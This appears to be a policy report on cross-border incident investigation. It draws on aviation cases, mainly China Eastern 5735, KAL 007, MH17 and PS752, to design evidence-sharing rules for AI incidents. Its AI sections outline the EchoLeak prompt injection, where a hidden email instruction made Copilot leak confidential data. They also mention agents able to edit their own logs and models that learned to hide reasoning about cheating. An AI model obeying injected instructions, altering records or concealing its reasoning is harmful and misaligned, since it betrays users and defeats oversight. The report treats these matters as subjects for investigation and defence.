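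Negotiators would have to compare these American differences with China's equivalent list and with its state secrets law, which is more likely to keep shared evidence hidden than to expose it. China might fear that evidence it gave Washington would be published, while Washington might fear losing access to evidence it gave China.

### The evidence in one AI incident

Activity logs provide the most information about a single event of all the kinds of evidence that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists. The paper defines an activity log as a record of every input and output of the agent. This includes the user's request, the web pages or emails the agent read, its reasoning trace (the text a model generates while working through a task), its actions, and the results from each filter or other program around the model.

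The paper's worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and files. An attacker could email hidden instructions that led the model to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

Public information partly explains EchoLeak. The model had access to an inbox that strangers could write to, and the software around the model did not detect the malicious instructions or stop the confidential data from leaving. But the public information does not establish whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised the text as foreign and complied anyway. These faults may need different repairs. To tell them apart, investigators would need the logs, the reasoning traces and the records of how Microsoft changed its defences.

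Suppose an attacker had used the flaw before the fix to steal files from a Danish shipping company, and Denmark led the investigation. The holders and time limits below are inferences from the paper's categories and common retention periods.

| Evidence | Likely holder | How soon it may disappear | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email with hidden instructions | The shipping company | When someone deletes it | Private correspondence and a working attack |
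| Prompts, files the agent read, and its replies | Microsoft | Often 30 to 90 days, or at once under a zero-retention contract | The company's files and its staff's personal data |
| Reasoning traces | Whoever ran the model | The same, if anyone stored them | Information that could help rivals imitate the model |
| Records from filters and surrounding software | Microsoft | The same | Weaknesses in other customers' defences |
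| Model version, settings, documentation and change logs | Microsoft and the model's developer | Documents may last years, but a working copy may be retired sooner | Design and training methods |
| The agent's permissions and what it fetched | Microsoft and the shipping company | Settings may change with the next update | Account details and internal access rights |
| The server that received the stolen files | A hosting company, perhaps in a third country | Minutes, if the attacker wipes it | Other customers' data |

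Denmark would have direct control over little more than the first row and part of the sixth.

AI companies keep logs for short periods because storage costs money and deleting data protects users. According to May 2026 documentation reviewed in *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Some approved customers can have their data excluded altogether. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation begins or the agent does riskier work, such as handling money or reading material about weapons. It also suggests strict limits on who qualifies for zero retention.

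American air traffic facilities generally keep their recordings for 45 days, according to the FAA, though some older equipment keeps them for only 15. That is long enough because people usually notice a crash the same day. In the Medicare breach, 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded what its agent had done. A 45-day log would have been gone by then. OpenAI could reconstruct the breach because it could still review its agents' past runs. An AI agreement should set retention periods according to how long incidents take to discover, which for agents probably means at least several months.

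Denmark would also need a rule like paragraph 3.4 that let it ask the United States to have Microsoft immediately preserve all the evidence. Microsoft would still have to repair the flaw right away, just as an airport has to clear its runway. But a repair changes the evidence, so the company should first save a copy of the system as it was when the attack happened.

### What an AI flight recorder would need

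Annex 13 sets out how to read flight recorders, but the requirements for recording flight data are in Annex 6. An AI agreement based only on Annex 13 could leave investigators without recorded data to examine.

An AI system's recorder would have to capture the inputs and outputs of every component, with the time, the model version and an anonymised identifier for the user. It should also keep the settings of each run, because investigators may need to run the same version again. An aircraft's recorder can show that the stabilizer moved, and engineers can usually work out why from the design. With an AI model, often the only way to test an explanation is to change one thing, such as removing hidden text from an email, and see whether the behaviour changes.

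The agent must not be able to write to or delete the recorder, but an agent that administers a company's computers may have permission to edit its own logs.

Investigators would also need some assurance that the company had not altered the record. *Beyond Training* assesses the available technology:

- Anthropic and Google already attach cryptographic signatures to parts of their models' reasoning records. These help the provider check that a record is intact, but a form that outsiders can verify is not yet in use.
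- Secure hardware can prove which program ran on a chip. The paper estimates that building this into commercial AI services would take two to three years.
- A hardware-backed certificate for every output is probably five to ten years away.

The paper finds no adequate mechanism against a capable state that runs the model itself. An open-weight model on a private computer has no shared monitoring. A recorder would therefore work best for commercial services whose operators mostly cooperate, and an agreement would have to treat a missing record as a finding in itself.

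Reasoning traces are the closest equivalent to a cockpit voice recording, but OpenAI gives customers only summaries, so an affected state may have to go to the developer for the full text. A trace also doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research in which models that developers had penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide it. Pilots leave things unsaid too, and investigators check what they said against the flight data. AI investigators should check a trace against the agent's recorded actions in the same way.

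### Inspection on the holder's premises

Companies will object, often correctly, that this evidence contains trade secrets. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore proposes giving investigators access in stages. An incident report would contain redacted logs and public documentation, and investigators could then ask for the complete logs. After a severe incident, they might get access to the code surrounding the model or to its inner workings, on the company's premises or through a controlled interface. As a precedent for supervised access, the paper cites pre-release testing of OpenAI's o1 model by British and American government institutes.

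On-site inspection keeps the model's weights in the building, and investigators can ask the engineers questions as they go. But they would be relying on the company's equipment, and they could not repeat a test after returning home if they doubted the result. A sealed copy of the logs would at least allow a later comparison.

Companies that grant access voluntarily may withdraw it after an embarrassing incident. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a recommendation by Machado, Gor and Bilgin of The Future Society, a policy organisation, for a statutory right of access to incident data. It also notes that the AI Act's scientific panel can raise concerns about general-purpose models but has no independent power to compel access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the access of an employee and a right to publish. These evaluators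 could be useful witnesses after an incident, but their right to publish would conflict with a rule like paragraph 5.26 unless the agreement dealt with it.

Personal data is harder to exclude from an investigation. Sidhu and colleagues list balancing comprehensive user data against privacy as an open problem in monitoring AI incidents. Redaction helps with routine reports, but in the EchoLeak case the text of a private email caused the failure. Investigators would sometimes need the original, so Annex 13's approach of allowing access while restricting further use fits better than deletion. The protected records would differ from aviation's, which include recordings of crew members' voices at work. An AI list should cover users' conversations, employees' statements and investigators' opinions, and could leave out records of the agent's own actions, as aviation leaves out raw flight data.

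Export controls can still apply to on-site inspection. Under American export rules, letting a foreign national inspect controlled technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the United States. China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and a cautious company might apply the same rule to a foreign safety investigator. Sanctions have caused similar trouble in aviation, where American help with Iran's inquiry into Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 needed licences.

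The two governments would have to settle these permissions before an incident, because the logs would be gone by the time a licence that takes months was granted. Paragraph 5.14.1 of Annex 13 recommends that states agree on limits to disclosure before they exchange information. A standing licence could cover logs, change records and supervised tests, but not weights or training methods. This would probably give investigators most of what they need, and one incident's logs rarely reveal how to build a model. However, logs of an agent helping someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid could be dangerous to share, because others could use them as instructions. The United States would also have to exempt foreign AI evidence from its public access laws, or China would have good reason to withhold its evidence.

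### Separating reports from liability in the EU

*Beyond Training* summarises Michael Chatzipanagiotis's 2026 argument, published in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*, for separating incident reporting from liability. The EU's current scheme combines the two. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidance, reporting is meant to provide early warning, accountability for providers, timely correction and transparency. By contrast, paragraph 3.1 of Annex 13 makes prevention the only purpose of an investigation. The AI Act also backs its reporting deadlines with fines, and the EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI carried both into a new Article 75(1a), according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

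The provider then investigates its own incident. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically require AI system providers to report the result, although the authorities have extensive powers to investigate non-compliance. A company that discovers an embarrassing cause therefore has little incentive to write it down clearly.

Aviation also uses voluntary reporting to encourage candour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA to collect confidential safety reports. NASA cannot punish the people who submit them. The California report also notes that aviation reporting can carry limited immunity from enforcement.

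Critics could object that AI companies, unlike airline pilots, may be rich firms, and that protecting their reports would help them avoid responsibility for harm. This worry is fair if protection covers everything a company hands over, because the company could then keep damaging documents out of court by reporting them. Annex 13 avoids much of this problem by directing courts to the original source. The EU could do the same, leaving logs and internal documents available to regulators and victims while restricting the use of statements that employees gave to safety investigators.

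It could also keep its fines for late or missing reports, which are compatible with protecting what a company's engineers say. The harder change would be institutional, because the authority that receives a report can also act against the company that sent it. Chatzipanagiotis's second proposal, an independent investigation authority, addresses that problem, but the new body would need staff who understand the models and a right to get logs before companies delete them.

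## The China Eastern 5735 investigation and its unpublished findings

In 2022, American and Chinese investigators worked together to recover the data from China Eastern Flight 5735, a Chinese airliner that had crashed. Four years later, much of that data became public under American law, while China had still not published a Final Report.

On 21 March 2022, China Eastern Airlines flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou, dived from cruising altitude into a hillside in Guangxi, in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China was the State of Occurrence, the State of Registry and the State of the Operator, so it led the investigation. The United States took part as the State of Design and Manufacture. The 737-800 predates the 737 MAX and does not have MCAS.

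### Reading the damaged recorders

Annex 13 entitled the United States to appoint an accredited representative, but the American team still needed visas, and China's COVID-19 quarantine threatened to delay them. China granted the visas on 29 March. *US downloading China Eastern cockpit voice recorder* (Thomas, 2022) reported that the NTSB had sent three investigators, including Sathya Silva, and that a small Boeing team was also travelling.

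The impact left a crater 65 feet deep and more than 49,000 pieces of debris, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022). Searchers took two days to find the cockpit voice recorder and six to find the flight data recorder, which lay five feet underground.

Chinese investigators examined the voice recorder first. An official of the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), the regulator that led the investigation, thought the recording material was in relatively good shape (Reuters' *China examines cockpit voice recorder from crashed airliner*). By 4 April the recorder was at the NTSB's laboratory in Washington, the agency confirmed to the trade publication AIN (2022). The flight data recorder went there too.

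Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, a blog post summarising the NTSB's file, describes the laboratory work by four NTSB engineers and six CAAC staff. Five of the flight data recorder's six memory chips were readable, but the silicon in the sixth had shattered, so the team could reconstruct only about 83 percent of the data. Three attempts to download the voice recorder failed. The engineers traced the problem to broken address lines and bent connector pins, rebuilt the connector, and recovered all four audio channels in excellent quality.

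The NTSB's report on this work is dated 1 July 2022, so both governments had the recorder data within about fifteen weeks of the crash.

### What the public learned between 2022 and 2025

CAAC published a preliminary report on 20 April 2022. It found that the crew held valid licences, had rested enough and had passed their health checks. It also found no abnormality in the weather, the radio communications or the aircraft before take-off, and it named no cause.

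On 17 May the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that flight data showed someone at the controls had put the aircraft into the dive. One of its sources was familiar with the American officials' preliminary assessment. *China Eastern Airlines crash may have been intentional nosedive, black-box data shows* (Whitley, 2022) covered the same indications for Bloomberg the next day. If the *Journal*'s information came from the investigation, the leak broke the confidentiality rule in paragraph 5.26 of Annex 13. American law also prohibited the NTSB from releasing it at that point. CAAC has denied that the crash was intentional.

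CAAC issued short statements near the first two anniversaries of the crash. In March 2023 it called the accident "very complicated and very rare". In March 2024 it repeated that it had found no problems with the aircraft, the crew or the weather. It issued no statement at the 2025 or 2026 anniversary, although Annex 13 calls for a public statement every year until the Final Report appears.

In May 2025 CAAC refused a member of the public's request for the investigation's progress report, according to a letter that circulated on Chinese social media. A year later journalists were still trying to confirm that the letter was authentic. Flightradar24's *China Eastern Airlines flight 5735 crashes en route to Guangzhou* includes an English translation, which states that releasing the report "may endanger national security and social stability." The letter cites Article 14 of China's regulations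 on disclosing government information, which bars the release of information that could cause such harm, and Article 36(3), which lets an agency refuse a request on those grounds. The requester had 60 days to ask CAAC to reconsider and could then sue. AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* also reported the refusal, citing a Hong Kong news outlet.

If it is, the grounds are unusual for an accident investigation. Annex 13's balancing test considers harm to investigations, but CAAC's letter did not mention witnesses, cooperation or unfinished work. Nor did it explain how a progress report on an airline crash could threaten national security. The wording suggests that a progress report exists, though an official could have used the same wording without checking whether one did.

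### What the NTSB released

In January 2026 a Chinese citizen asked the NTSB for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a US law that lets anyone, including foreigners, request federal records. The agency replied on 29 April and published the material on its website on 1 May under investigation number DCA22WA102, so accounts give different release dates. According to Fliegerfaust, the NTSB found 2,818 relevant pages and released 1,959 of them, with two spreadsheets and three files of flight data. It withheld the rest as proprietary, deliberative or private.

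The flight data recorder captured this sequence:

1. During the cruise at 29,000 feet, both fuel switches went to the "cutoff" position within about a second.
2. The engines slowed, and the autopilot disengaged at almost the same moment.
3. About three seconds later, one of the control columns moved sharply forward.
4. The control wheels turned back and forth, and the aircraft rolled through at least 360 degrees while descending at an angle of up to 40 degrees.
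5. About 23 seconds after the switches moved, at around 26,000 feet, the recorder lost power because the engines no longer drove the generators.

An accidental bump is unlikely to have moved the switches. A pilot has to pull each one out before it will move, John Cox, a safety consultant and retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press in a story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal. A faulty sensor is also an unlikely explanation, because it might register a movement that never happened but would not slow both engines. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis identified no technical fault that would explain the crash.

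Cox, the former NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti and the former Australian investigator Neil Campbell all concluded that someone had probably cut the fuel deliberately. The evidence for that is strong, but the evidence about who did it and why is much weaker.

| Evidence | What it covers | What it cannot establish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Switches, controls and engines, down to about 26,000 feet | Whose hands moved the controls | Public since 2026 |
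| Cockpit voice recorder | Voices and sounds, continuing on battery power after the other recorder stopped | Movements that made no sound | CAAC only |
| Position signals broadcast by the aircraft | Altitude and rate of descent, down to 3,225 feet | What the crew were doing | Public since 2022 |

### Who acted, and what happened after the data ends

The 737's two control wheels are set to move together, so a record of their position does not show which pilot was turning them. In *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash*, a *New York Times* story carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, Guzzetti argued that the jerky movement of the wheels suggested a fight. A pilot who wants to roll an aircraft normally turns the wheel smoothly in one direction, but these wheels went back and forth. Cox agreed that the movement pointed to a struggle but called the evidence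 neither overwhelming nor conclusive.

Three pilots were on the flight, one more than a 737 normally needs. The flight data does not show which of them were in the cockpit, or whether anyone else was. In 2022 the *Journal* reported that American officials were focusing on a pilot, but that someone could have broken into the cockpit. Chinese commentators have speculated about individual pilots by name, but nothing in the released data supports this speculation.

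Some interpretations go beyond what the data support. According to the blog View from the Wing, the crash looked like a clear case of sabotage by one of the pilots. In Regan's CNN report, *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, safety analyst David Soucie reasoned that a crew who had cut the fuel by mistake would have turned the switches back on, and he saw no sign that anyone had tried. But the recorder ran for only about 23 seconds after the cutoff, while the aircraft was rolling and diving, so a pilot trying to regain control might not have reached the switches before the recording ended. The design of the switches is better evidence of intent than the lack of a restart.

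Flightradar24's receivers tracked the jet down to 7,425 feet, where it levelled out and climbed to about 8,600 feet before diving again. The flight data recorder had already stopped by then, so the released files do not show whether someone pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The voice recorder may have captured what the people in the cockpit were doing.

### What became of the cockpit audio

Airliner voice recorders normally keep separate channels for the crew's microphones and a general cockpit microphone, which could help investigators identify who was speaking. The general microphone might also have picked up a struggle. The NTSB sent the four recovered recordings to CAAC and kept no copies.

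The public does not know why the NTSB did not keep the audio. Gilles Demaneuf, who reviewed the files in the online thread *China Eastern Airlines Flight MU5735*, could make no sense of it after the engineers had worked so hard to recover the recording. One plausible explanation is that China asked for this, or the NTSB offered it, so that no American agency would hold a recording someone could request. A lead state could reasonably set that condition before sending such a sensitive recording abroad.

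If a copy had been retained, American law would probably still have kept the audio private, because section 1114(c) of Title 49 of the US Code bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit recordings. The NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal* treats this as a ban on releasing any cockpit voice tape but allows the release of a transcript, so a retained copy might have led to requests for one.

It would also have given investigators outside China a way to check a future Final Report. If CAAC publishes a transcript, the engineers who recovered the audio will have only their memories to compare it with.

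### Why Article 26 did not apply

Article 26 of the Chicago Convention does not cover an aircraft that crashes in the country where it is registered. China's duties to investigate, notify the United States, accept a US representative and publish its findings therefore all came from Annex 13.

Because a Chinese aircraft had crashed in China, China's obligations to the United States in the investigation came from Annex 13 and not from Article 26 of the Chicago Convention. This made them easier to avoid, since Article 38 lets a state depart from the Annex's Standards but not from Article 26. Article 26 would not have helped the United States even if the plane had crashed abroad, because it gives rights only to the State of Registry, which was China.

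At most, the CAAC letter therefore conflicts with the Annex. Whether it is a breach depends on how the publication rules are worded and on any differences China has notified to ICAO. ICAO cannot order a member state to publish a report.

### The American statute and the two-year limit

The release rested on section 1114(f) of Title 49, which covers the NTSB's part in foreign accident investigations. Under the official text on govinfo, the NTSB "shall release" records from these investigations once the lead state issues its final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. It may disclose them earlier if the lead state authorizes it.

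A separate provision allows the NTSB to cite information from a foreign investigation at any time when it makes safety recommendations. If the recorder had revealed a fault in the 737-800, the agency could have warned airlines in 2022 without waiting for China or for the two years to pass.

Congress added the rule on foreign investigations in 1996 as a concession to other countries, because section 1114(a) makes the NTSB's records available to anyone who asks, with some exceptions. Without the 1996 rule, a journalist could have requested the Chinese data in the summer of 2022, and the NTSB would have needed another legal ground to refuse. The rule was still in force in 2026. Counsel Stack's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* lists the amendments to section 1114 and shows that those of May 2024 changed only subsection (b), on trade secrets and other confidential information.

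For flight 5735, the two-year period ended on 21 March 2024. The NTSB did not publish the records then, although under the statute it "shall release" them. Instead, it treated the deadline as the date from which it had to answer requests. Its FOIA guidance likewise describes section 1114(f) as a bar on release before the deadline. The records stayed private for another two years, until the agency answered the request of January 2026.

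### Whether the release fits Annex 13

The NTSB had warned China about the deadline. *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an unofficial online copy of part of the release, includes an email that Silva sent on 20 March 2024 to Captain Lin Hang, who headed CAAC's accident investigation division. She wanted CAAC to know that the United States had filed differences from Annex 13. She quoted paragraphs 5.26 and 6.2, which forbid disclosure without the lead state's express consent, and then the American statute. She explained that requests might start arriving the next day and that the flight data was the most sensitive material that could be requested.

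Silva also told Lin that, from an investigator's point of view, the NTSB would prefer CAAC to release any data in its final report. She asked when the report might appear, because knowing would help her handle requests. There had been none by then, but she expected some from the media soon.

Lin replied the next day, thanking Silva for her detailed explanation and asking to discuss the matter in a virtual meeting. The NTSB blacked out the rest of his reply under FOIA's Exemption 5, which the agency's guidance describes as protecting its internal deliberations. The public therefore cannot tell whether China objected, asked for a delay or consented.

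Without China's consent, the release contradicted the text of paragraphs 5.26 and 6.2. The United States did not commit a breach, because it had notified ICAO under Article 38 that its law differs on this point. ICAO sends such notices to every member state, so China could have known in 2022 what would happen to records it shared with the NTSB.

Paragraph 5.14.2 may complicate the release because it separately forbids a state that holds recorder data from disclosing it without the lead state's consent. Silva did not mention the paragraph in the email. If the American notice does not cover it, the flight data is the hardest part of the release to reconcile with the Annex.

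Silva's email also suggests a practical failure. She wrote to make sure CAAC was aware of the differences, but CAAC had handed over the recorders two years earlier, and the law on what the NTSB could do with the data changed the next day. Someone may have explained the differences in 2022, but this should happen before the other country sends the evidence.

### China's response and the argument over disclosure

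China has said almost nothing about the release. CAAC and China Eastern did not respond to questions from Reuters, and a foreign ministry spokesperson declined to answer one at a press briefing. According to Fliegerfaust, Chinese social media platforms began removing posts about the documents within about a day.

The NTSB has emphasised that it does not lead the investigation and that Chinese officials must determine the cause, according to Walsh's *NTSB Data Points To Fuel Cutoff In Deadly China Eastern 737 Crash*. Boeing referred questions to CAAC, according to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026).

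Tony Stanton of the Australian consultancy Strategic Air gave the best reason for caution. He told CNN that the sequence was very hard to reconcile with an ordinary failure of both engines, but that the material does not prove motive, intent or who moved the switches. In his view, the control movements need to be interpreted alongside the full validated data, the voice recording and the lead authority's analysis. The usual objection to releasing evidence piecemeal is similar: the public fills the gaps with guesses. But China held the missing evidence and had declined to publish it, so waiting for all of it would have meant waiting indefinitely.

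In published interviews, former investigators mostly discussed what the data meant, and none objected to the release. An investigator could still reasonably worry that a government expecting Washington to publish its evidence after two years might send its recorders to another laboratory or read them badly at home. China sent these recorders to Washington 26 years after Congress wrote the rule, which suggests that the rule had not been much of a deterrent. It may deter more now that other governments have seen it applied.

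The case for disclosure rests partly on the victims' families, who had no official explanation for four years, and partly on safety. After the Germanwings crash, Europe recommended keeping two people in the cockpit, partly to stop anyone crashing an aircraft alone. Flight 5735 had three pilots. If the voice recording, which only China can disclose, shows that all three were in the cockpit, regulators would have reason to doubt how much protection that recommendation gives. Cox told the Associated Press that pilots are often reluctant to report mental health problems because getting recertified can be long and arduous. A report that examined the crew's circumstances could help other countries decide whether to change their recertification rules.

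Keeping the findings secret probably did less immediate harm than it would have after the Lion Air crash, because the flight recorder data did not suggest a defect in the thousands of other 737-800s in service.

### Terms for sharing AI evidence with a rival

The laboratory work succeeded because both sides needed it. China needed the NTSB's expertise in reading damaged recorders, and the United States wanted to know whether a widely used American aircraft had a dangerous fault. The job was also narrow, requiring ten people to recover the data from two devices, and one flight's data has little commercial or military value.

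Some work on AI incidents could be as narrow. Investigators might need to recover damaged logs, or rerun the same version of a model on the same inputs to see whether it repeats a mistake. A US–China agreement could start with technical requests like these and leave the lead state to determine the cause. But the logs may reveal much more than flight data. Suppose an American open-weight model controls the cranes at a Chinese port and injures several dockworkers, and China asks an American government laboratory to help recover the logs. Those logs could contain the port's schedules, passwords and security arrangements.

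Section 1114(f) would not protect the port's logs, because it covers only "foreign aircraft accident investigations". An American agency that received the logs could withhold them only under FOIA's general exemptions, such as those for trade secrets and personal information. One exemption covers information that another statute prohibits an agency from releasing, but a promise of confidentiality in an ordinary agreement between the two governments would probably not qualify, since it is not a statute. Congress would have to pass an AI version of section 1114(f) before American officials could promise a Chinese agency that its evidence would stay private for a fixed period.

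Two years of confidentiality is a long time in AI, and a company may have retired the model by then. But a shorter period gives a partner more reason to send nothing. It would be better to vary the period by type of record. Facts about how the model failed should reach developers and other governments quickly, as section 1114 already allows the NTSB to use foreign information in safety recommendations. Logs that describe a foreign port or power grid could stay confidential for much longer, perhaps permanently.

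The agreement should also settle who keeps copies. For the cockpit audio, the laboratory did the work and returned the only files. That arrangement would reassure a government sharing sensitive logs, but nobody else could check the evidence later. The laboratory could address this by keeping a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, so the agency could publish it without harm. If the lead state later released the file, anyone could use the hash to confirm that it was the one the laboratory had recovered. A hash would not help if the lead state released only a summary or a transcript.

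None of this would make a reluctant lead state publish. Beyond CAAC's short statements, public information about flight 5735 came from public tracking data, a leak and a release under an American statute. China could not stop the NTSB from releasing the flight data, but the United States still could not obtain a Chinese account of the cause. Two countries with such different disclosure laws will get the same result with AI incidents unless they agree on publication beforehand.

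An AI agreement could require a limited factual report to become public on a fixed date, whether or not the lead state has finished its analysis. One model is the NTSB's laboratory report of July 2022, which described what the recorders contained and how the engineers had read them. Chinese staff were on the team that produced it. China would probably insist on an exception for national security, and the United States might too. An exception that either government could invoke alone, without giving reasons, would have let China withhold its findings on flight 5735.

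## Investigations led by a state that may be at fault

The Chinese government kept its findings on flight 5735 to itself, although nothing published suggests that it caused the crash. A government has much stronger reasons for secrecy when its own armed forces may have fired on an airliner. Annex 13 makes no exception for such cases, and ICAO's 2028 amendment will not force the government to give up the lead in the investigation.

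Missiles brought down three of the airliners below and probably the fourth.

| | Korean Air Lines 007 (1983) | Malaysia Airlines 17 (2014) | Ukraine International 752 (2020) | Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | ICAO, twice | The Netherlands, by delegation from Ukraine | Iran | Kazakhstan |
| Who first held the recorders | The Soviet Union | Separatists in eastern Ukraine | Iran | Kazakhstan |
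| Time until a laboratory outside the suspected state read them | Over nine years | About a week | Six months | About two weeks |
| What outsiders could do | Four governments observed the 1993 reading | Several states took part | Canada had only an expert's rights | Azerbaijan, Russia and Brazil took part |
| What investigators published | Reports in 1983 and 1993 | Final Report in 2015 | Final Report in 2021, with little on the military | Preliminary and interim findings |

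### Korean Air Lines 007

A Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983 with 269 people on board. It drifted north of its route for more than five hours and entered Soviet airspace. A Soviet fighter pilot fired two missiles at it near Sakhalin. At least one hit, and everyone on board died. According to ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*, the ground controllers who ordered the attack assumed that the airliner was an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft.

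The KGB's chairman told the Soviet leadership that the wreck lay in neutral waters. If he was right, South Korea would have led an ordinary Annex 13 investigation as the State of Registry. But Soviet divers reached the wreck first, recovered both recorders within two months and sent them to Moscow. The Soviet government told ICAO that nobody had found the recorders.

ICAO's first fact-finding report came out in December 1983. ICAO cannot subpoena people or documents, so its team relied on simulations and what governments volunteered. The team could offer only competing explanations for the navigation error. Moscow held some of the missing evidence, but the US Air Force had also reused its Alaskan radar tapes, within 30 hours according to the Justice Department's later account.

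The inquiry restarted only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1992 President Boris Yeltsin released secret documents about the flight. Korean officials complained that they had received a transcript of the last minutes of radio communications but not the recorder itself, The Moscow Times reported in *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*. ICAO's Council voted that December to complete the investigation and asked for the original tapes.

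The handover took place in steps, which ICAO (1993) described in an interim report to its Council:

1. On 7 January 1993 France agreed to let ICAO use the BEA's laboratory, with the French experts working under ICAO's authority. The agreement covered confidentiality, transport and safekeeping.
2. The next day Russia signed an undertaking to give ICAO the "original and unaltered" tapes. Russian officials handed them over in front of the press and representatives of Japan, South Korea and the United States.
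3. On 11 January the BEA began reading the tapes, while experts from all four governments watched and helped.

A government under suspicion had held these tapes for nine years, so the investigators had to rule out tampering. They examined the tapes physically, compared them with recordings from Anchorage and Tokyo air traffic control and from the Soviet military, and found no contradictions. The United States also supplied a National Security Agency transcript of the Soviet pilots' radio calls, according to ICAO, and Russia contributed 93 photographs of wreckage and belongings, a 1983 underwater video and radar plots. It would have been very hard to forge a recording that agreed with all of this evidence.

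ICAO completed its *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* on 28 May 1993, little more than five months after the Council's vote. The flight data showed that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading since shortly after take-off. The crew had either left the autopilot in heading mode or switched it to the navigation system when the aircraft was too far from the planned track for the system to take over. Nothing suggested that they knew they were off course.

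British diplomats at ICAO reported in a telegram, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), that Russia, South Korea, Japan and the United States would all accept the report's sections on facts and analysis, but Russia and South Korea disputed its conclusions for different reasons. The Council therefore released the report without endorsing it. Later that year a Russian panel cleared the Soviet Union and blamed the airliner's crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Absolves Self in Downing of S. Korea Jet in ’83* (1993). ICAO's team had criticised the Soviet authorities for firing despite doubts about the aircraft's identity.

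This investigation took place largely outside Annex 13. According to ICAO's minutes, when Kenya and Saudi Arabia asked what part the Annex played, Japan's representative replied that the four governments had treated it as guidance and had not mentioned it in their formal requests. The mission was based on the Council's decision and the consent of the governments that held the evidence.

### Malaysia Airlines 17

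A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. Ukraine was the State of Occurrence, but Russian-backed separatists controlled the crash site. Ukraine also had a conflict of interest, because it had closed the airspace only below the airliner's cruising altitude. Within a week it delegated the investigation to the Netherlands.

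The separatists gave the recorders to Malaysian officials after about five days, and the AAIB read them in Britain. Fighting delayed recovery of the wreckage until November. In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that the warhead of a Buk surface-to-air missile had exploded beside the cockpit. Although Ukraine had delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, the Board also found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely before the crash.

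The board calculated an area of about 320 square kilometres from which the missile could have been launched, but left a separate criminal investigation to determine who fired it. Russia disputed the findings of both inquiries. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence, and none has gone to prison for it.

### Ukraine International 752

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied this for three days, then admitted it and continued to lead the investigation, as Annex 13 entitled it to do. Its accident investigation board was not independent of its aviation authority, although the Annex requires independence.

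In January Iranian officials admitted that they could not read the recorders. Al-Monitor (2020) reported that they had asked the United States and France for the technology without getting a positive reply, and were looking for equipment to buy. The BEA read the recorders in Paris in July. Canada's government later complained in *Flight PS752* that Iran had had nine weeks to arrange this before the pandemic restricted travel.

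Reading the flight recorders in Paris gave outsiders a way to check Iran's account. When Iran published a short summary of the recordings in August, Canadian investigators could confirm that it matched what they had learned in France, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB confirms receipt of the flight recorder readout report* (2020).

The dead included 55 Canadian citizens and 30 permanent residents, so Annex 13 gave Canada the right to send an expert, a narrow role for countries whose citizens have died. Iran allowed more than that. Two investigators from Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) spent six days in Tehran and examined the wreckage, and a recorder specialist went to Paris. But Iran never granted Canada's requests to appoint an accredited representative, so the Canadians could not listen to the cockpit voice recording or work directly with the flight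 data.

Ukraine, which did have an accredited representative, got around this in February 2021 by making the Canadian expert a technical adviser to its representative. This gave Canada access to the draft report.

American sanctions added another obstacle. The NTSB accepted Iran's invitation to take part, but American investigators and Boeing needed US Treasury approval. Two days after the crash, the Treasury secretary promised waivers, Shepardson reported for Reuters. General Electric had its licence by 21 January, according to Radio Farda (2020). Two weeks is quick for a sanctions licence, and getting it that fast required a public promise from a cabinet member.

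Iran's Final Report of March 2021 attributed the attack to a missile unit that mistook the airliner for a threat because the unit's radar was misaligned, and whose operator fired without permission. The TSB broke with its usual practice by commenting publicly on another country's report. In the statement *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) called the explanation plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. The report did not explain how the misalignment happened, how much training the operator had, or why communication with the command centre failed. Iran's investigators held that military activities fell outside an Annex 13 investigation, and the TSB disagreed.

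Iran's investigators relied on the military's assurance that it had taken adequate corrective action, according to the law firm AHBL's *What But Not Why*. Canada's ministers said the investigators' report had "no hard facts or evidence".

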